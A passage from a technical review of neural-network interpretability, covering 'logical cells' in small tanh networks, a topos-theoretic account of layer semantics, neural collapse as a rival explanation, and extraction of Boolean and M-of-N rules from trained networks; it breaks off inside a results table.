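Contradictions reveal slightly less than half of the failures. Belfiore and colleagues found no contradictions in their own data, and on data unlike the training set, the neurons tended to stop saturating instead. They point out that a proposition is more likely to be true when many neurons carry it, but this helps only if the neurons don't all fail on the same inputs.

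### The theory of a layer state

The propositions read from a layer's state are the axioms of a theory, which consists of everything that follows from them. For the state (+1, +1, +1), the axioms are "E or H", "E or EH" and "E or H" again, and the theory includes E and "not H". A neuron in the middle interval contributes an axiom that is always true, so it adds nothing.

A theory decides a proposition if it proves or disproves the proposition. With only neurons I and II, the state (−1, +1) disproves H but does not decide between E and EH. The claim that a layer is sufficient then means that every state of the layer decides which condition holds.

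"Every state" could mean every combination of signs, every combination without a contradiction, or every combination that real inputs produce. The three neurons above have eight combinations of signs, of which six contain no contradiction. If E inputs in the data never produce −1 in neuron I, only five of the six occur. Belfiore and colleagues prefer the combinations that occur, even though the result then depends on the data.

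### Scoring what a neuron excludes

Belfiore and colleagues score a neuron by adding 1/4 for each condition that each of its values excludes. A value that leaves two conditions possible scores 1/4, and a value that leaves one scores 1/2. Neurons I, II and III each score 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while IV and V each score 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A neuron that all three conditions fix at the same end scores 0. When they automated the method, they instead scored each value of a neuron by its number of zeros in the table of exclusions.

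Measuring a sentence's information by the possibilities it excludes goes back to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They imagine a census of three people, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person belongs to one of four groups, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves 4 results possible and excludes 60. The content of a sentence is the set of results it excludes, and its measure, cont, is the total weight of those results. If all 64 results have the same weight, this sentence has a cont of 60/64, about 0.94.

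The pointing task has only three possible results. With equal weights, "E or H" has a cont of 1/3 and E has a cont of 2/3, the same ratio as 1/4 to 1/2. But when sentences are combined, each excluded result counts only once. If neurons I and III are both at +1, each excludes EH, so their combined cont is still 1/3. If neuron II is also at +1, H is excluded as well and the combined cont rises to 2/3.

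Belfiore and colleagues note that the value of a group of neurons is not the sum of its members' values. The scores of neurons IV and V total 1.5, and together the two neurons identify every condition, but two copies of neuron IV have the same total and never distinguish H from EH. A neuron's score also adds what an output of +1 excludes to what an output of −1 excludes, although no single input can produce both outputs.

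Any measure based on exclusion gives its highest score to a contradiction, which excludes everything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this and describe a self-contradictory sentence as "too informative to be true". In a network, the contradictory state (+1, +1, −1) therefore scores higher than any state that identifies the condition. In the table of exclusions, a neuron always at +1 gets three zeros in its row for −1, a value it never takes. Restricting the score to states that occur avoids both problems.

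Belfiore and colleagues score a whole layer by dividing the number of propositions that a state proves by the number that follow from the correct answer, then taking the lowest result over all the states that occur. The three conditions give seven propositions, leaving out the one that is always false. If the answer is E, four of these follow: E, "E or H", "E or EH" and "E, H or EH". A state that proves E scores 4/4 = 1. A state that proves nothing stronger than "E or EH" also proves "E, H or EH", so it scores 2/4. A later version of the score takes the average over inputs. If a layer identifies the condition for 99% of inputs and leaves two conditions open for the rest, its lowest score is 0.5 and its average is 0.995. The lowest score is the more relevant one for an observer who needs an argument for every answer.

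These scores assume that someone draws every possible conclusion from the axioms. Carnap and Bar-Hillel make this explicit by describing an "ideal" receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics. Belfiore and colleagues suggest that a practical measure should also count how many neurons a proof needs and how many branches it has. They add that the score is defined from an observer's point of view and "implies no obligation for the network by itself". They use the network's weights as evidence about its own computation.

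### When two layers have to agree

Belfiore and Bennequin (2021) extend the account from one layer to a whole network in *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer has a formal language for stating propositions. The activations of a layer are grouped into states, and a map assigns a theory to each state. Translations connect the languages of neighbouring layers. For each training input, some propositions must be true at the output. They say the network has a semantic functioning if the theory at every layer, once translated, is coherent with the theory required at the output.

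They also write down a stricter condition. Let x be the activations of one layer, F the computation that produces the next layer's activations, S the map from activations to theories, and T the translation from one language to the next. The condition is

S_next(F(x)) = T(S(x))

An observer who runs the network forward one layer and then reads the theory must get the same result as one who reads the theory first and then translates it.

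For example, suppose neurons I, II and III feed a layer containing neurons IV and V. Both layers use the language of E, H and EH, so the translation changes nothing. The state (+1, +1, +1) means E, so the next layer must have IV at +1 and V at −1. If the weights produce −1 in both, the next layer's theory is H and the condition fails. It also fails if the next layer has only neuron IV, because an H input then gives "H or EH", which is compatible with H but weaker.

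A less obvious failure can occur when the first layer has only neurons I and II. Their state (−1, +1) means "E or EH", but the next layer might correctly identify E for some of these inputs and EH for others. No translation can turn the same theory into two different ones, so the next layer must be using something the reading left out, such as the exact size of the activations. The condition therefore implies that two inputs with the same theory at one layer have the same theory at the next. An observer can test this without first working out the translation.

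Belfiore and Bennequin report that they verified the agreement in small networks "only approximatively", meaning that it held with high probability over the activations, but they give no figure there. Even exact agreement on ordinary inputs would not establish the use claim, because an observer could find the same agreement by reading an idle copy of a useful neuron, such as h3 in the XOR network.

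### What the topos adds

A topos is a mathematical structure that resembles the collection of all sets but can have its own logic. Membership in an ordinary set is either true or false, but a topos can have more truth values, represented by an object called the subobject classifier. Belfiore and Bennequin show that for a simple chain of layers, a truth value specifies the layer from which a proposition holds. A chain of three layers has four truth values, because a proposition can hold from the first, second or third layer onwards, or not at all. They think this suits networks in which an observer can deduce more about the output from later layers.

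A stack adds structure to each layer, such as the input transformations that should leave the answer unchanged. In image recognition, for example, moving a cat to the left should not change the answer "cat". Belfiore and Bennequin use this structure to prove a theorem about when translations between layers preserve logic. Propositions can pass from later layers back to earlier ones if the structures of neighbouring layers are related by a fibration, a kind of regular projection from one to the other. They can also pass forward if every transformation in these structures is reversible and the projection reaches the whole of the later structure. Training does not guarantee these properties, which belong to the mathematical model of the network.

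The theorem also implies that translating a proposition from a later layer to an earlier one and back recovers the original. Translating from an earlier layer to a later one and back can lose detail because earlier layers have richer languages. For example, "the eye alone pointed left" might become "the eye alone moved" at the output, and translating this back gives "the eye alone moved, in any direction".

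The general account also extends the idea of content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that the cont a sentence j adds for someone who already knows i equals the cont of "if i then j". In the three-neuron example, let i be "E or H" and j be "E or EH". "If i then j" is false only for H, so its cont is 1/3, the same amount that neuron II added to neuron I. Belfiore and Bennequin apply the same operation to a theory by replacing each axiom R with "if Q then R". From this they define measures of ambiguity and of the information that theories share, using methods from topology.

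The deductions in the pointing task need only the table of exclusions, not this theory. The theory is useful mainly because it specifies what a reading of several layers has to satisfy and allows layers to have different languages. It does not determine which propositions an observer should try. Belfiore and Bennequin describe their text as partly an analysis of working networks and partly a conjectural framework. In the survey *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning*, Jia, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this line of research groundbreaking but say that its practical applicability is still debated.

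### What the observer has to supply

The method depends on saturation, so it can miss a neuron that carries all the information an observer needs. Suppose a neuron always outputs 0.1 for E, 0.2 for H and 0.3 for EH. Its activation identifies the condition, but all three values fall in the middle interval, so the method finds no exclusions. A layer can therefore contain the information even when the method finds no logical cells in it.

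The observer also needs to know the conditions beforehand and to have inputs labelled with them. The conditions must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. When neurons I and II are both at +1, they exclude EH and H, and the observer concludes E only because no other condition remains. If someone gives the network a foot movement and both neurons happen to be at +1, the observer will still conclude that the eye moved. Belfiore and colleagues ask how a network could know that its conditions are exclusive. They answer that it learns this in training, which penalises any mixture of the three answers. The deduction doesn't depend on their explanation, because the observer applies the rule.

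Saturation is relative to a data set. A neuron that stays at −1 for every recorded H input may respond differently to a new kind of H input, and then +1 no longer excludes H. Even if the neuron behaves the same way under each condition, an exclusion can become much less reliable when some conditions become more common, as in the example where the share of H inputs rose from one third to 80%.

The observer chooses the propositions. A data set of 100 inputs has 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30, and each could serve as a proposition. Belfiore and colleagues accept that testing them all is impossible in practice. They compare the choice to physics, where an experiment's result depends on what the experimenter decides to measure.

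The pointing task shows how much this choice matters. At a direction of 90 degrees, one input neuron is active for E and H but not for EH. An observer who knows the direction can therefore exclude EH when the neuron is active, and both E and H when it is inactive. The input neurons provide enough propositions of this kind to deduce the condition for every direction, and some of the neurons also allow a good estimate of the direction itself. An observer who allows propositions about direction would therefore give the input layer the highest possible score, before the network has done any computation. The hidden layers score higher than the input layer only because Belfiore and colleagues restrict the propositions to combinations of E, H and EH.

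## What the logical-cell experiments found in small networks

An observer can deduce an answer this way only if training produces neurons that stay near one end of their range. Belfiore and colleagues looked for such neurons in fully connected networks small enough to train on a laptop, with one to three hidden layers of 25 to 55 neurons. One group of networks did the pointing task, and the other had to describe how two coloured bars overlap.

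### The pointing task

The first task comes from neuroscience. Neromyliotis and Moschovakis (2017), in *Response Properties of Motor Equivalence Neurons of the Primate Premotor Cortex*, trained two macaque monkeys to look at targets on a screen and point to them. They studied neurons that fire before and during movements of either the eye or the hand. Such neurons could represent where a movement should go, but not which part of the body makes it. Belfiore and colleagues built an input layer of 55 artificial neurons loosely based on these cells, and trained networks to recover information that is only implicit in that layer.

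Each input neuron has a preferred direction and responds less as the movement turns away from it. The preferred direction can differ between the three conditions, E, H and EH, so an observer can't infer the direction or the condition from a single activation. The hidden neurons compute tanh(4x) and have no bias.

The network has four output neurons. The first two give a point in a plane, where E, H and EH sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The corner nearest this point is the network's answer. The other two outputs give the cosine and sine of the direction. Training minimises the squared distance between the four outputs and their correct values, so the last hidden layer has to encode the direction as well as the condition.

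### More layers, more logical cells

Belfiore and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against direction, with one curve for each condition. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they then counted the conditions that fix it, including those under which its activation varies with direction but keeps the same sign.

| Conditions that fix the neuron | One hidden layer (50 neurons) | Two hidden layers (25) | Three hidden layers (25) | Two hidden layers, last one doubled (50) |
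|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at the same end | 35 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Two, at opposite ends | 0 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Three, not all at the same end | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Three, all at the same end | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 7 | not given | 26 |
| None, or unclear | 5 | 2 | 1 | not given |
| Not described | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

With one hidden layer, most neurons can identify a condition, but only for some directions. If E and EH both keep a neuron positive, an H input makes it negative for only part of the circle, so the observer needs other neurons for the remaining directions. Belfiore and colleagues checked by inspection that the neurons together covered the whole circle.

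In a second hidden layer, 23 of the 25 neurons were logical cells. Eight of them were of types I, II and III from the earlier example, which together identify the condition whatever the direction. In a third hidden layer, 18 of the 25 neurons belonged to groups that can identify the condition in this way. Eleven were of types I, II and III, and the other seven each separated one condition from the other two. Three neurons of this last kind, one for each condition, together have a single state for each condition: (+1, −1, −1) for E, (−1, +1, −1) for H and (−1, −1, +1) for EH.

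### A wider layer and a different output code

Doubling the last layer of the two-hidden-layer network from 25 to 50 neurons had the opposite effect. The network still learned the task, and at least one condition still fixed 48 of the 50 neurons. But the number of neurons that different conditions fixed at opposite ends fell from nine out of 25 to five out of 50. Belfiore and colleagues say that the network's "logical functioning collapses", though these counts suggest a less dramatic change.

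These neurons matter because an observer can tell two conditions apart for every direction only if some neuron is at +1 for one and −1 for the other. Five may still be enough. If each of the two neurons that all three conditions fix separates a different condition from the other two, those two neurons alone identify every condition. Belfiore and colleagues don't report which conditions they separate. The wide layer may therefore have lost only spare copies of its deductions.

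The paper concludes that adding a layer helps the logic and widening a layer harms it, even when the number of weights is similar. This conclusion depends on the size of the deepest network, but the paper gives two different sizes. Its text describes hidden layers of 50, 25 and 25 neurons, which need 4,725 weights, compared with 5,450 in the wide network. Its table lists 55, 50 and 25, which need 7,125, or 31% more than the wide network. If the table is right, depth may not explain the difference, because the deeper network also had many more weights.

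The output code mattered too. Belfiore and colleagues replaced the triangle with a single neuron that should output −1 for E, 0 for H and +1 for EH. The network classified the movements very well, but logic alone could not identify the condition, even from all the neurons in the last hidden layer together, so the logical reading failed to explain how the network solved the task. The difficult condition was H, in the middle of the scale. The researchers infer that logic appears only when the output code respects the symmetry between the answers, although they compared only these two codes.

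### Coloured bars

In the second task, the input is a one-dimensional picture containing a red bar and a green bar, about 5 and 3 units long. The picture is either a circle or a line segment, 18 units long. One set of 55 input neurons detects red and another detects green. The network has to classify the bars as disjoint, partly overlapping, or green inside red. The positions of the two bars completely determine each picture, so Belfiore and colleagues could plot a neuron's response to every possible input as a coloured square.

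With one hidden layer, the neurons in the circular version responded in waves as either bar moved around the circle. This resembles Fourier analysis, which represents a function as a sum of waves. With two hidden layers, the waves depended on the distance between the bars. With three, the neurons switched between −1 and +1 instead of responding in waves.

| Circular version | Disjoint | Included | Overlapping | Unclear |
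|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, second layer (50 neurons) | 20 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Two hidden layers, second layer (25) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Three hidden layers, second layer (50) | 26 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Three hidden layers, third layer (25) | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A "disjoint" neuron has one sign when the bars are disjoint and the opposite sign for the other two answers. An observer with one "disjoint" neuron and one "included" neuron can deduce any of the three answers, because bars that are neither disjoint nor included must partly overlap.

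Belfiore and colleagues suggest that the "overlapping" neurons disappeared because overlap needs a more complex logical formula. A simpler explanation is geometric. The green bar lies inside the red one when their centres are less than 1 unit apart, partly overlaps it between 1 and 4 units, and is disjoint from it beyond 4. A neuron that switches once as this distance grows can separate "included" or "disjoint" from the other two cases. To pick out "overlapping", it has to switch on and then off again, which a wave-shaped activation does naturally.

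The extra logic did not come with better accuracy. The network made errors on about 1% of inputs with two hidden layers, and adding a third did not reduce the error rate. The line-segment version also had only "disjoint" and "included" neurons in its third hidden layer. The paper's counts for these two types, 15 and 11, add up to one more than the number of neurons in the layer.

### New lengths and swapped colours

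In these pictures the red bar was always longer, so "only red is present here" and "only the longer bar is present here" were true of exactly the same training inputs. No recording from the training data could show which of the two a neuron tracked. Belfiore and colleagues separated them by changing the pictures after training:

| Change | Errors |
|---|---|
| Lengths 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 5 | 12% |
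| Colours swapped, same lengths | 12% |
| Both changes | 8% |

When the colours were swapped, neurons that had been saturated wherever only red was present became almost saturated wherever only green was present. They had responded to the longer bar, not its colour. An observer who had labelled them "red without green" would have made no mistakes on the training data but would have been wrong about most pictures with swapped colours.

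Belfiore and colleagues then trained a network on bars of either colour with lengths 2, 4, 6 and 8, and tested it on lengths 3, 5 and 7. It had to choose between four answers, because either bar could now contain the other, and it made about 1% errors. Two neurons in its third hidden layer were enough to determine the answer:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 25 | Neuron 1 allows | Neuron 25 allows | Conclusion |
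|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | overlapping, green in red | disjoint, green in red | green in red |
| +1 | −1 | overlapping, green in red | overlapping, red in green | overlapping |
| −1 | +1 | disjoint, red in green | disjoint, green in red | disjoint |
| −1 | −1 | disjoint, red in green | overlapping, red in green | red in green |

No reading could use fewer neurons, since one two-valued neuron can distinguish only two answers.

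The logical behaviour depended on the training data. When Belfiore and colleagues included many pictures in which the two bars coincided exactly, accuracy remained good but most of the logical behaviour disappeared. They left such pictures out of the later experiments, so the results come from tasks chosen partly because logical cells appeared in them.

### Do the output weights match the deductions?

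The evidence so far concerns tracking and sufficiency. To connect this evidence with the network's own computation, Belfiore and colleagues examined the weights between the last hidden layer and the output. In one of their examples, half of the pictures also contain a blue bar. The network has to classify each picture by whether the blue bar is present and by how the red and green bars relate, which gives six possible answers.

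They first looked for groups of three neurons that determine every answer. About 5% of triples did, which would be roughly 115 of the 2,300 triples in a layer of 25 neurons. For each triple, they multiplied a table of its output weights by its table of excluded conditions. A neuron at +1 adds its weights to the scores of the six answers, and a neuron at −1 subtracts them. The product includes a neuron's effect when the condition fixes its value; otherwise, the effects of +1 and −1 cancel. Each column of the product M shows how much the triple's fixed values add to each answer's score under one condition.

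If the weights carry out the deduction, M should be close to the identity matrix, with large numbers on the diagonal, where the answer matches the condition, and zeros elsewhere. The paper measures this with

score = sum of |diagonal entries of M| − ⅙ × sum of |all entries of M|.

The subtraction sensibly corrects for chance, because weights assigned to the six outputs at random would score about zero on average. Triples that determined more conditions tended to have higher scores and larger weights. The paper shows this in plots but gives no correlation coefficient. It concludes that "weights precisely perform the proofs".

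The score doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It ignores signs, so a triple whose weights count against the right answer under every condition scores as well as one whose weights support it. It can also change when the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose there are three classes, and each of three neurons is at +1 for its own class and −1 for the others. In one network, each neuron adds its activation to its own class's score. In another, it subtracts its activation from the scores of the other two classes. For an input of the first class, the results are:

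| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron adds to its own class | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each neuron subtracts from the other classes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bar networks turn such scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. These differences are the same in both rows, so the two networks give identical answers. But the second product is twice the identity matrix, while the first has −1 everywhere off the diagonal. With ⅓ in place of ⅙, since there are three classes, the measure is 0 for the first network and 4 for the second. A low value therefore doesn't show that the weights fail to carry out the deduction, though comparisons between triples in the same network may still be informative.

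The correlation suggests that the neurons an observer finds most useful also have strong connections to the output. Some correlation is unavoidable, because the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer and is nearly always right. The correlation doesn't show that the answer depends on any particular triple, since the same layer contains many similar neurons. An intervention could test for that dependence. In the four-answer network, for example, switching neuron 25 from +1 to −1 changes the observer's conclusion from "green in red" to "overlapping". If the network's answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on this pair alone.

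### Neural collapse as a rival explanation

Belfiore and colleagues interpret their results as the spontaneous appearance of reasoning. But logical cells could also be a by-product of good classification. If the activations in the last hidden layer depend only on the class of the input, each neuron has one value per class, and any cut divides the classes into two groups. An activation above the cut then means that the input belongs to a class in the upper group, so every neuron stands for a union of classes whether or not the network reasons.

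Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach this situation when training continues after they have stopped making errors on the training data. The activations for each class gather around the class average until the variation within a class is negligible, which they call neural collapse. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. Logical cells likewise became clearer with depth.

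The propositions in the bar experiments fit this explanation well. Every proposition that a single neuron decided was a combination of the output classes. In the four-answer network, a neuron for "the red bar is longer" would have been useful, because together with "one bar is inside the other" it determines which bar is inside, but no such neuron appeared. The premises an observer reads from the last hidden layer are therefore partial versions of the answer, such as "disjoint or red in green". The observer learns little from them about which features of the picture led to the answer.

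Collapse alone doesn't explain why the activations are close to −1 or +1; the activation function also seems to matter. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) studied wide networks on a task with three classes. With S-shaped activation functions, large groups of neurons became active for the same combination of classes, such as the first and second but not the third. With ReLU, a few neurons, one for each class, carried most of the class information. With no activation function, every neuron responded to every class to varying degrees.

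Van Meegen and Sompolinsky assigned classes at random to unrelated inputs, so their task required no reasoning, yet neurons standing for unions of classes still appeared. The combinations depended on the target output for wrong classes. When it was 0.1, all six combinations of one or two classes appeared. At 0.5, every neuron was active for at least two classes. Their theory may not apply directly to the logical-cell networks, because they needed a penalty on large weights that depends on the amount of data, which they say is not common practice. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) shows that two-valued neurons can also be produced deliberately, by adding a term to the training objective that moves the classes to corners of a hypercube.

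### What the output code predicts for the pointing task

The last hidden layer in the pointing task can't collapse to three points, because the network also has to output the direction. A simplified model by Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, still explains much of what Belfiore and colleagues found. Massion and colleagues let the activations of the last hidden layer take any values and minimise the squared error plus penalties on large weights and activations. They prove that, when classes are equally common, the activations within each class collapse to a single point whatever the output code, but the arrangement of the class averages depends on the code. The collapse happens because replacing the activations in a class with their average never increases the squared error, and it reduces the penalty unless they were already equal.

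In this model, the best activation of each neuron is a linear function of the target outputs. Applied to the four outputs of the pointing task, this gives

activation = c + r cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of the movement, r and θ₀ are constants for each neuron, and c also depends on the condition. The corners of the triangle add up to zero, so the three values of c do too. A condition keeps the neuron at one sign for every direction when c is further from zero than r.

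Suppose r is 0.3 and c is 0.8 for E, −0.7 for H and −0.1 for EH. E keeps the neuron positive, H keeps it negative, and its sign under EH varies with direction, as with neuron II in the earlier example. If two conditions keep a neuron positive, both their values of c are above r, so the third must be below −2r and keeps the neuron negative. The model therefore rules out neurons whose sign is fixed and the same under two conditions but varies under the third, and neurons whose sign is fixed and the same under all three.

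Neither kind appeared among the neurons described in the deepest network, where 11 had two conditions at opposite ends and seven had all three fixed but not at the same end. With two hidden layers, however, seven of the 25 neurons were of a kind that the model rules out. The model also partly matches the results for the single-output code. That code's targets are −1, 0 and +1, so c is zero for H and no neuron should be fixed under H. In the network with two hidden layers, the three neurons with two conditions at opposite ends all separated E from EH, as the model predicts, but in eight others H and another condition shared the same sign. The model produces the main types of logical cell from the output code alone, even though it ignores the limits that earlier layers impose and the tanh at the output.

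### Limits of the collapse explanation

Collapse is probably not the whole explanation either. The bar networks still made errors on about 1% of inputs, so they may not have reached the phase of training that Papyan and colleagues describe. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms their finding on training data but reports that collapse does not occur on test data, so logical cells that depended on it could be less reliable on new inputs. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky saw this with a small set of natural images, where the clear combinations of classes disappeared on test images.

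Binary codes can also carry class information without collapse. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the signs of the activations in the last hidden layer and classified each image by the training images with the most similar signs. In large enough networks, this was about as accurate as the network itself, even when activations varied more within classes than between them. Replacing the size of every activation with a random number while keeping its sign lowered a tanh network's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, whereas flipping 20% of the signs reduced it almost to chance.

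This supports the idea that a tanh network's signs carry most of the information that matters for classification. It supports logical cells less strongly, because the method compares about a thousand signs at once in the feedforward networks, and no single sign needs to stand for a union of classes. The signs alone also lost substantial information in narrow or shallow networks, and the logical-cell networks are narrow.

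Belfiore and colleagues recognise that propositions built only from the output classes are a limitation. They say that recurrent networks and groups of interacting networks later developed propositions outside this set, and call this a positive but weak answer to whether networks can invent logic. Collapse to the output classes would not explain such propositions. The paper cites a 2021 internal Huawei report, *Logical Information Cells, Part II*, for these results. The report does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check how the neurons were found or how often they occurred.

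### Missing controls

The counts seem to come from one trained network of each design. Belfiore and colleagues planned a study of how much the counts vary, but they report no repeated runs from different random starting weights. A change from 15 to 10 neurons of one type may therefore be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 35 neurons of one kind with one hidden layer and none with three.

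They also report no untrained network for comparison. This matters most for the first hidden layer of the pointing task, because all its inputs are positive. Before training, a neuron with mostly positive random weights can already stay positive for every direction under two or three conditions. Some of the 35 neurons with two conditions at the same end might therefore have had that pattern from the start. Random weights are less likely to put two conditions at opposite ends, because each condition produces about the same total input.

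According to the acknowledgements, three colleagues confirmed the preliminary results with their own experiments, but the paper gives no data from those experiments. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky provide some independent support for the pattern of activations, since they found neurons with similar class combinations in a different task. However, their labels were random, which makes it harder to interpret the pattern as reasoning.

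## Extracting Boolean rules from threshold units and binary networks

To find logical cells, an observer runs a network on labelled inputs and records what each neuron's values exclude. The observer can skip this step for threshold units, which are step neurons whose inputs and output each have only two possible values. The weights and threshold alone determine when such a neuron switches on, so the observer can write this condition as a formula.

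### From weights to a formula

Suppose three inputs are each 0 or 1, and a neuron switches on when 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. The observer lists the sets of inputs whose weights reach the threshold, beginning with the smallest sets:

| Inputs at 1 | Sum of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | reaches the threshold |
| x2 | 1 | too low |
| x3 | 1 | too low |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | reaches the threshold |
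| x1 with x2, x3 or both | 3 or 4 | redundant, because x1 is enough |

The sets {x1} and {x2, x3} are minimal, meaning that removing any input from them takes the sum below the threshold. Each minimal set becomes an AND of its inputs, and an OR joins the ANDs. The neuron therefore computes exactly "x1 or (x2 and x3)" for all eight input combinations.

This works only if all the weights are positive, so that switching on another input can never switch the neuron off. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, remove negative weights by replacing each input that has one with its negation. One of their examples is 3x1 − 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 5. Since x2 equals 1 − (not x2), this is equivalent to 3x1 + 5(not x2) + 6x3 ≥ 10. The only minimal set is {not x2, x3}, with a sum of 11, so the neuron computes "x3 and not x2". The input x1 never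 makes a difference, although an observer who went through the weights one by one would probably have given it a role because its weight is 3.

Listing every set quickly becomes slow, because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Liu and colleagues take the inputs in order of weight, largest first. If the next input, x, reaches the threshold by itself, they write "x or" and continue with the other inputs. If the other inputs can't reach the threshold without x, they write "x and", subtract its weight from the threshold and continue. In the first example, x1 reaches 2 alone, which gives "x1 or …". The remaining condition is x2 + x3 ≥ 2, which x3 can't satisfy without x2, so the full rule is "x1 or (x2 and x3)". When neither case applies, the algorithm may have to treat x = 1 and x = 0 separately, which can double the work at each input.

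### Rules that count

Suppose a neuron has 20 inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 11. It is on exactly when at least 11 of its inputs are on. Written as an OR of ANDs, the same rule needs one AND for each minimal set of inputs. Any 11 inputs form a minimal set, so the formula has 20!/(11! × 9!) = 167,960 ANDs, in which inputs appear 1,847,560 times.

An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of N conditions hold. It becomes an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. Neurons with unequal weights can follow such rules too. With weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8, any two inputs reach the threshold but no single input does, so the rule is "2 of 5". Liu and colleagues' algorithm finds this rule, while an older algorithm gives ten separate ANDs. But Liu and colleagues' test requires the rule to cover all the inputs. With weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and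 a threshold of 29, the neuron follows the rule "3 of the first 6", and the seventh input is irrelevant. Their algorithm returns a long nested formula instead.

### Rule extraction from trained networks

Towell and Shavlik (1993) made M-of-N rules important in rule extraction with *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. They began with possibly incomplete or wrong rules about a subject and built a network with a neuron for each conclusion in the rules. They then trained the network on examples and extracted corrected rules from it.

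Their first method, SUBSET, searches for sets of weights that reach the threshold and stops after a fixed number. It produced about 300 rules for each of two problems from molecular biology. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these rules were variations on a pattern. In one example, four rules with three conditions each amounted to "if at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E are true, then A". Their second method, MofN, looks for this pattern directly:

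1. Group a neuron's incoming connections by weight, and give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
2. Remove groups that never decide whether the neuron is on.
3. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, using a steeper activation function.
4. Write each neuron as a rule, and simplify it to "M of these N" where possible.

In step 2, the program sets the input from one group to zero for each training example and checks whether the receiving neuron changes between on and off. The conditions that remain in a rule therefore matter to that neuron, at least on the training examples. But steps 1 to 3 change the network, and the rules exactly match the changed network rather than the original. Towell and Shavlik reported that the rules still came close to the original network's accuracy and did at least as well as rules from methods that correct the initial rules directly.

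The method needs activations close to 0 or 1. It also needs training to leave the meaning of each neuron more or less unchanged, because the names in the extracted rules come from the rules that Towell and Shavlik put into the network. They found that meanings were usually quite stable in their networks. An observer of an ordinary network has no such names. Thrun objected that information in trained networks is often distributed over many neurons, in which case a single hidden neuron typically has no clear meaning.

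Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, dropped the requirement that a network start from rules. His algorithm approximates each neuron by a Boolean function and works with any training method. It needs only an activation function that never decreases as the weighted sum grows, such as the sigmoid. He applied it to data on votes and mushrooms, and extended it to continuous measurements of iris flowers. Finding the approximation exactly takes exponential time, so the practical version limits how many conditions an AND can contain. Liu and colleagues point out that the algorithm may find no formula if the limit is too low and may take too long if it is too high. The neuron "at least 11 of 20" is a good example of the problem because it has 167,960 ANDs, each with 11 conditions.

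### How error and complexity vary by layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how long a rule has to be to describe a neuron accurately. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Choose the cut on the neuron's activation that gives the most information about the network's answer.
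2. For each of its inputs, choose the cut that gives the most information about whether the neuron is on.
3. Negate the inputs with negative weights, and sort all the inputs by the size of their weights.
4. Test the rule "M of the first N inputs" for every M and N, and keep the one with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree, and β sets the penalty for complexity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure complexity by writing the rule as an OR of ANDs and counting how many times inputs appear in it. They take the logarithm of this count and divide it by its largest possible value, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A rule with a single condition scores 0. For a neuron with 20 inputs, "at least 11 of 20" scores 1, although it is easy to understand. The measure therefore makes counting rules look much more complex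 than a reader would find them.

For one neuron in a network trained on pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was "5 of 13", meaning that at least 5 of 13 conditions must hold. With a mild penalty on complexity, the rule became "3 of 4", which had 1.7 times the error. With a heavy penalty, it became a single condition, with about five times the error.

The main comparison used three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons with no activation function, and an output layer.

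| Network | First two layers | Third layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | accurate rules were complex | worst of the four layers | simple, accurate rules |
| tanh | about the same lowest error as ReLU, with much simpler rules | simpler rules than ReLU, but still worse than the first two layers | simple, accurate rules |
| ReLU, with the first three layers trained to reproduce images | lower error than the ordinary ReLU network in the second layer | better than in the other two networks | no accurate rules of any complexity |

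In the second layer of the tanh network, rules with a complexity of 0.18 had an error of 6.6%, and rules with a complexity of 0.048 had an error of 8.4%. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that tanh allows simpler rules because it saturates, so fewer inputs make a small difference. They think many inputs in the third layer were too weak to belong in a rule but had a large effect together. Their search could also have missed better rules, although on small networks an exhaustive method found rules at most about 3 percentage points more accurate at similar complexity.

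The results for the output layer look very good:

| Data | Complexity and accuracy without a penalty | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
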